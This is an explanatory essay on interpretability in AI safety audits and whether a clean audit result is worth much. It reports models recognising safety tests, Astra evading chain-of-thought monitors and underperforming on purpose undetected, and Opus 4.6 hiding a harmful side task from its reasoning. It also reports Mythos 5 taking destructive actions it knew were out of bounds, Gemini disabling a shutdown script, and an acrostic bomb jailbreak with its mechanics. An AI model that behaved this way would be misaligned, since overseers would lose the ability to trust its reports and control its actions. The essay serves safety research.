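Interpretability has had its largest reported effect on the problem of models recognising safety tests, since a model that does so may behave better than it would in ordinary use. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, by Google DeepMind's interpretability team, describes an example from Anthropic. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, the rate of misaligned behaviour on its existing tests had dropped to 0%, but the model had also become much better at recognising the tests. Researchers then subtracted from its internal activity a direction associated with being tested, and the rate rose to roughly 8%.

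This finding changed the assessment, because the original score had been misleading. But it came from steering along a single direction, not from a graph. Anthropic's researchers found that direction by comparing activity on prompts that indicate a test with activity on prompts that do not, much as others found the refusal direction. Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, notes that this simple method worked better here than more complex ones.

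Anthropic repeated the experiment on Claude Opus 4.6. Suppressing one of four such directions moderately increased misaligned behaviour. Suppressing the other three had much smaller effects, as did suppressing control directions from sentence pairs about unrelated matters, such as a train arriving or leaving. The reason for the increase is unclear. Opus 4.6 may behave worse when it treats a situation as real, or it may recognise misuse partly by checking whether the situation is a test, in which case suppressing the direction removes a normal safeguard.

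During training, the researchers also monitored features that represent the model's suspicion that it is being tested. These features were correctly active on about 1 in 1,000 of the transcripts, and they helped identify kinds of training task that made the model suspicious. The model usually wrote its suspicion down, so a text search would probably have found most of these cases.

### Effects on decisions

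No finding from a graph appears to have delayed or restricted a release. Anthropic saw more misbehaviour in some areas in Claude Opus 4.6 than in its predecessor, but says none of it was serious enough to affect the deployment assessment. AllThings.How reports that suppressing Claude Opus 4.7's awareness of being tested increased deceptive behaviour more than in earlier models, and that Anthropic had not fully resolved this finding before release. This secondhand account suggests that a troubling internal finding does not necessarily prevent a release.

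In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 still sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goal. Such actions are visible without interpretability analysis, but Anthropic's analyses also indicated that the model was aware at the time that they were out of bounds. If so, teaching the model which actions are forbidden would help little.

OpenAI relies more on reading what its models write. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra describes monitoring of the model's actions and chain of thought, and mentions no use of graphs or features. It also reports that this monitoring has become less reliable. Astra can control its written reasoning better than its predecessor and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When OpenAI instructed Astra to evade its monitors, the model could deliberately underperform in tests without being detected.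 OpenAI says these results show the need for audits that go beyond the chain of thought.

### What a clean result is worth

Suppose an auditor examines a model and finds nothing wrong. How reassuring this is depends on how often the audit would have found a problem if there was one. Let $p$ be the probability of a hidden problem before the audit and $d$ the share of problems the audit catches. If the audit never raises a false alarm, the probability that remains after a clean result is

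$$P(\text{problem} \mid \text{clean}) = \frac{p\,(1-d)}{p\,(1-d) + (1-p)}$$

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 models, 100 have a hidden problem. An audit that catches a quarter of the problems finds 25. The other 75 are among the 975 models that pass, so a model that passes still has a 7.7% chance of having a problem, compared with 10% before the audit. An audit that catches 90% leaves 10 problems among the 910 models that pass, or 1.1%.

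| Share of problems caught | Chance of a problem after a clean result |
|---|---|
| 0% | 10% |
| 25% | 7.7% |
| 50% | 5.3% |
| 90% | 1.1% |

Lindsey and colleagues gained satisfying insight on a quarter of prompts, but that figure measures how often a graph made sense to the people who drew it and is unrelated to the 25% in this table. An auditor might find a serious problem even if only one graph in a hundred is readable, or miss it even if every graph is readable, because the problem never arises on the chosen prompts. Nobody has measured what share of hidden problems an audit with attribution graphs would catch, which is why the group says an audit that finds no problems should change people's minds only a little.

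Researchers could estimate the share of problems that audits find by planting different problems in many models and auditing them blind. The estimate might be too high, because a planted problem may be simpler or more clearly represented than one that develops by accident. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* warns that models built for such studies can have odd quirks that do not occur elsewhere. The estimate would also go out of date if later models hid their goals better.

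False alarms reduce the value of an audit further. If the audit that catches a quarter of problems also flags 20% of sound models, it flags 180 sound models and 25 with real problems. Only 12% of its warnings are correct, and a clean result leaves a 9.4% chance of a problem. Alarms raised by features also need further investigation. In the tool-output case, features for deception were active, but the first explanation they suggested was probably wrong. Explaining a known failure is easier than detecting an unknown one, as the attempts to predict hallucinations showed.

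Some investigations reported in system cards found no sign of the problem they were looking for. For example, Anthropic found no internal evidence that Claude Opus 4.6 deliberately underperformed on a test of biology knowledge, though it called the investigation preliminary. The forum post *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* praises that later card for being open about its limits but argues that some of the card's verdicts are more confident than the methods justify. One reason the post gives is that most of the evaluators were models from the same family, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions.

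### Complexity and rare cases

Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, argue that researchers are looking for explanations at the wrong level, as meteorologists would be if they tried to forecast the weather by following each molecule. A modern model's weights fill terabytes, and the two doubt that anyone can reduce its behaviour to an explanation short enough for a person to hold in mind. They suggest that if this were possible, a much simpler model could do the same work.

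Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, replies that biologists have not given up on understanding living things, and that neural networks should be easier to understand because they are closed, deterministic systems that people built. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show that a complete explanation would be short. Lindsey and colleagues report that describing the model's mechanisms faithfully seems to require an overwhelmingly large causal graph.

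An audit does not need a complete explanation of the model. To decide whether Claude Opus 4.6 was lying about the tool, researchers had to compare two ways the model could have reached one number, without explaining how it writes English. A partial explanation can answer a narrow question, although it cannot rule out every other problem.

This reply does not address Hendrycks and Hiscott's second argument, that a summary of a model preserves its usual behaviour but loses the rare cases, which are often the dangerous ones. A graph of a single prompt partly avoids this problem because researchers can choose a rare case and examine it directly. Lindsey and colleagues did so with a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around a model's safety training. The prompt hid the word "bomb" in the first letters of other words and asked for instructions for making one.

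Claude 3.5 Haiku spelled out the word "bomb" and started to comply with the request for instructions, then refused after finishing its first sentence. The graphs suggested that it had not connected the word with the request until it wrote the two together. Its tendency to complete a grammatical sentence then delayed the refusal. When the researchers activated a feature for making a bomb as the model wrote the word, it could refuse at once. They also predicted that forbidding punctuation would postpone the refusal, and found that this made the jailbreak somewhat more effective.

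So a case study can explain a rare failure and predict how a change to the prompt will affect it. But the researchers started from a jailbreak they already had, so the objection still applies to failures nobody has thought to look for. The prediction also helps an attacker at least as directly as it helps a developer.

### The record so far

The AI Frontiers essay by Hendrycks and Hiscott lists methods that researchers once welcomed and later found inadequate. In one study of BERT, a neuron seemed to respond to a clear kind of sentence, but the pattern did not hold when researchers tried a different set of texts. In 2023, DeepMind researchers spent months analysing how the company's 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla performed one task, and the parts they identified worked less well when the format of the task changed slightly. Sparse autoencoders did worse than a simple baseline at detecting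 harmful intent in users' messages.

The essay calls the returns from this work "roughly nonexistent". Potts thinks this judgment is unfair to interpretability in general. He credits the discovery of induction heads with helping researchers design better alternatives to the transformer, and says that similar analysis contributed to many other improvements. But his examples concern what models can do, and he largely concedes that the essay is right about safety.

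Potts gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o, which at one point became extremely sycophantic, flattering and agreeing with its users. People noticed the problem from the model's behaviour, and developers fixed it by changing its later training and its standing instructions. As far as the public knows, studying the model's circuits did not help anyone foresee or fix it. In August 2025 Potts wrote that he still had no success story to point to.

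The Sonnet 4.5 audit has since come close to providing one, since it corrected a safety score that would have been far too reassuring. The audit supports interpretability in a broad sense, but gives little support to the study of circuits. It fits better with representation engineering, the alternative that Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer. Researchers using that approach find patterns spread over many neurons that correspond to a broad property such as honesty, and strengthen or weaken those patterns without tracing how the model computes them.

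The people on both sides have an interest in the outcome. Hendrycks and Hiscott's essay mentions several uses of representation engineering by their own group. Amodei leads the company that has invested most visibly in circuits, and he writes that he hopes to gain a commercial advantage from that work. Potts works on interpretability, which makes his concession about safety more persuasive than his general optimism.

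### Hypotheses for cheaper tests

Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in late 2025 that it had stopped trying to reverse-engineer networks completely. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* recommends choosing a task that bears on safety, measuring progress on it, and trying the simplest methods first. The team had spent much of 2024 improving sparse autoencoders on measures such as how accurately they reproduced a model's activity. It now thinks it learned little from these measures about whether the tools were useful. For example, it had predicted that classifiers built from interpretable features would work better on unfamiliar data, but they mostly didn't.

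One of the team's investigations shows why it favours simple methods. Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving a series of mathematics problems on a computer when it was told that it would be shut down before finishing them. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script, which looked like an attempt at self-preservation. The team read the chain of thought and found that the model was confused by two conflicting instructions. When the researchers stated clearly that shutdown took priority, the model always complied, and they ended the investigation without examining its internals.

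Lindsey and colleagues would not necessarily disagree, since they reply that graphs mainly supply hypotheses for simpler tools to test. The rhyme studies give that reply some support, because researchers probed and patched the line break after the graph of the carrot couplet had pointed to it. A behavioural test with changed hints can confirm that a model reasons backwards, even if the person running it has never seen a graph.

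The DeepMind team agrees with much of this. It says sparse autoencoders are good at revealing things nobody was looking for, citing the features for known and unknown names, the extraction of a hidden goal, and implicit planning. The team thinks researchers who already know what they want to study do better to collect examples of it and use simpler tools. It also says attribution graphs should be a standard tool for anyone who already has the transcoders to make them. It objects mainly to how much effort the field has spent on such tools.

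But graphs are not the only source of hypotheses. In the shutdown case, the right one came from the model's own text, and in the tool-output case a behavioural audit found the problem before anyone made a graph. The reply is strongest where neither a model's behaviour nor its written reasoning suggests the right explanation. It would be more convincing if researchers gave one group graphs and another only transcripts, then counted how many correct hypotheses each produced in the same time.

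Cases where developers can't rely on a model's chain of thought may become more common. In a test where Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a harmful side task without attracting attention, it referred to the task in its reasoning 26% of the time, compared with 74% for its predecessor. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture alarms* (2026) says that part of Astra's reasoning is no longer in natural language, though OpenAI researchers said the original report of this caused undue alarm. If developers can no longer rely on the chain of thought, they have more reason to look inside the model, but attribution graphs may not find what the text leaves out.

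*Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* argues that errors in the tools prevent very confident conclusions, and that these errors do not look easier to overcome than the weaknesses of behavioural tests. The post still recommends interpretability as one safeguard among several. It helps only if it catches problems that the other safeguards miss. If 100 of 1,000 models have a problem, as in the earlier example, and behavioural tests catch half of those problems, a model that passes has a 5.3% chance of having one. Adding a graph audit that catches a quarter of problems lowers this to 4.0% if the two methods fail independently. If the audit catches only problems that behavioural tests already find, the chance stays at 5.3%.

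Potts reaches a similar view by imagining that his livelihood depended on judging a model's risk. He would rely on large teams trying to make the model misbehave, and invest in interpretability to prepare for when those tests begin to fail.

Other researchers object that too much concern with immediate usefulness will prevent important discoveries. One commenter on the DeepMind post argues that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world, and that a focus on results within ten years would have excluded their work. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* calls the pragmatic view "quietly broken". The DeepMind team accepts that some researchers should follow their curiosity, but expects too many to do so because they enjoy it. It also admits that a chosen task can mislead researchers. For example, a lie detector that recognises only explicit statements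 of an intention to lie would score well on a test but miss strategic deception.

In April 2025, Amodei predicted that interpretability would become a reliable "MRI for AI" within five to ten years, but worried that very powerful systems could arrive first, as soon as 2026 or 2027. Anthropic aimed for interpretability to reliably detect most problems in models by 2027. In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment stress-testing at Anthropic, wrote that auditing models was "starting to get really hard", according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). He said the company would need new techniques, such as ones based on interpretability, to keep up.
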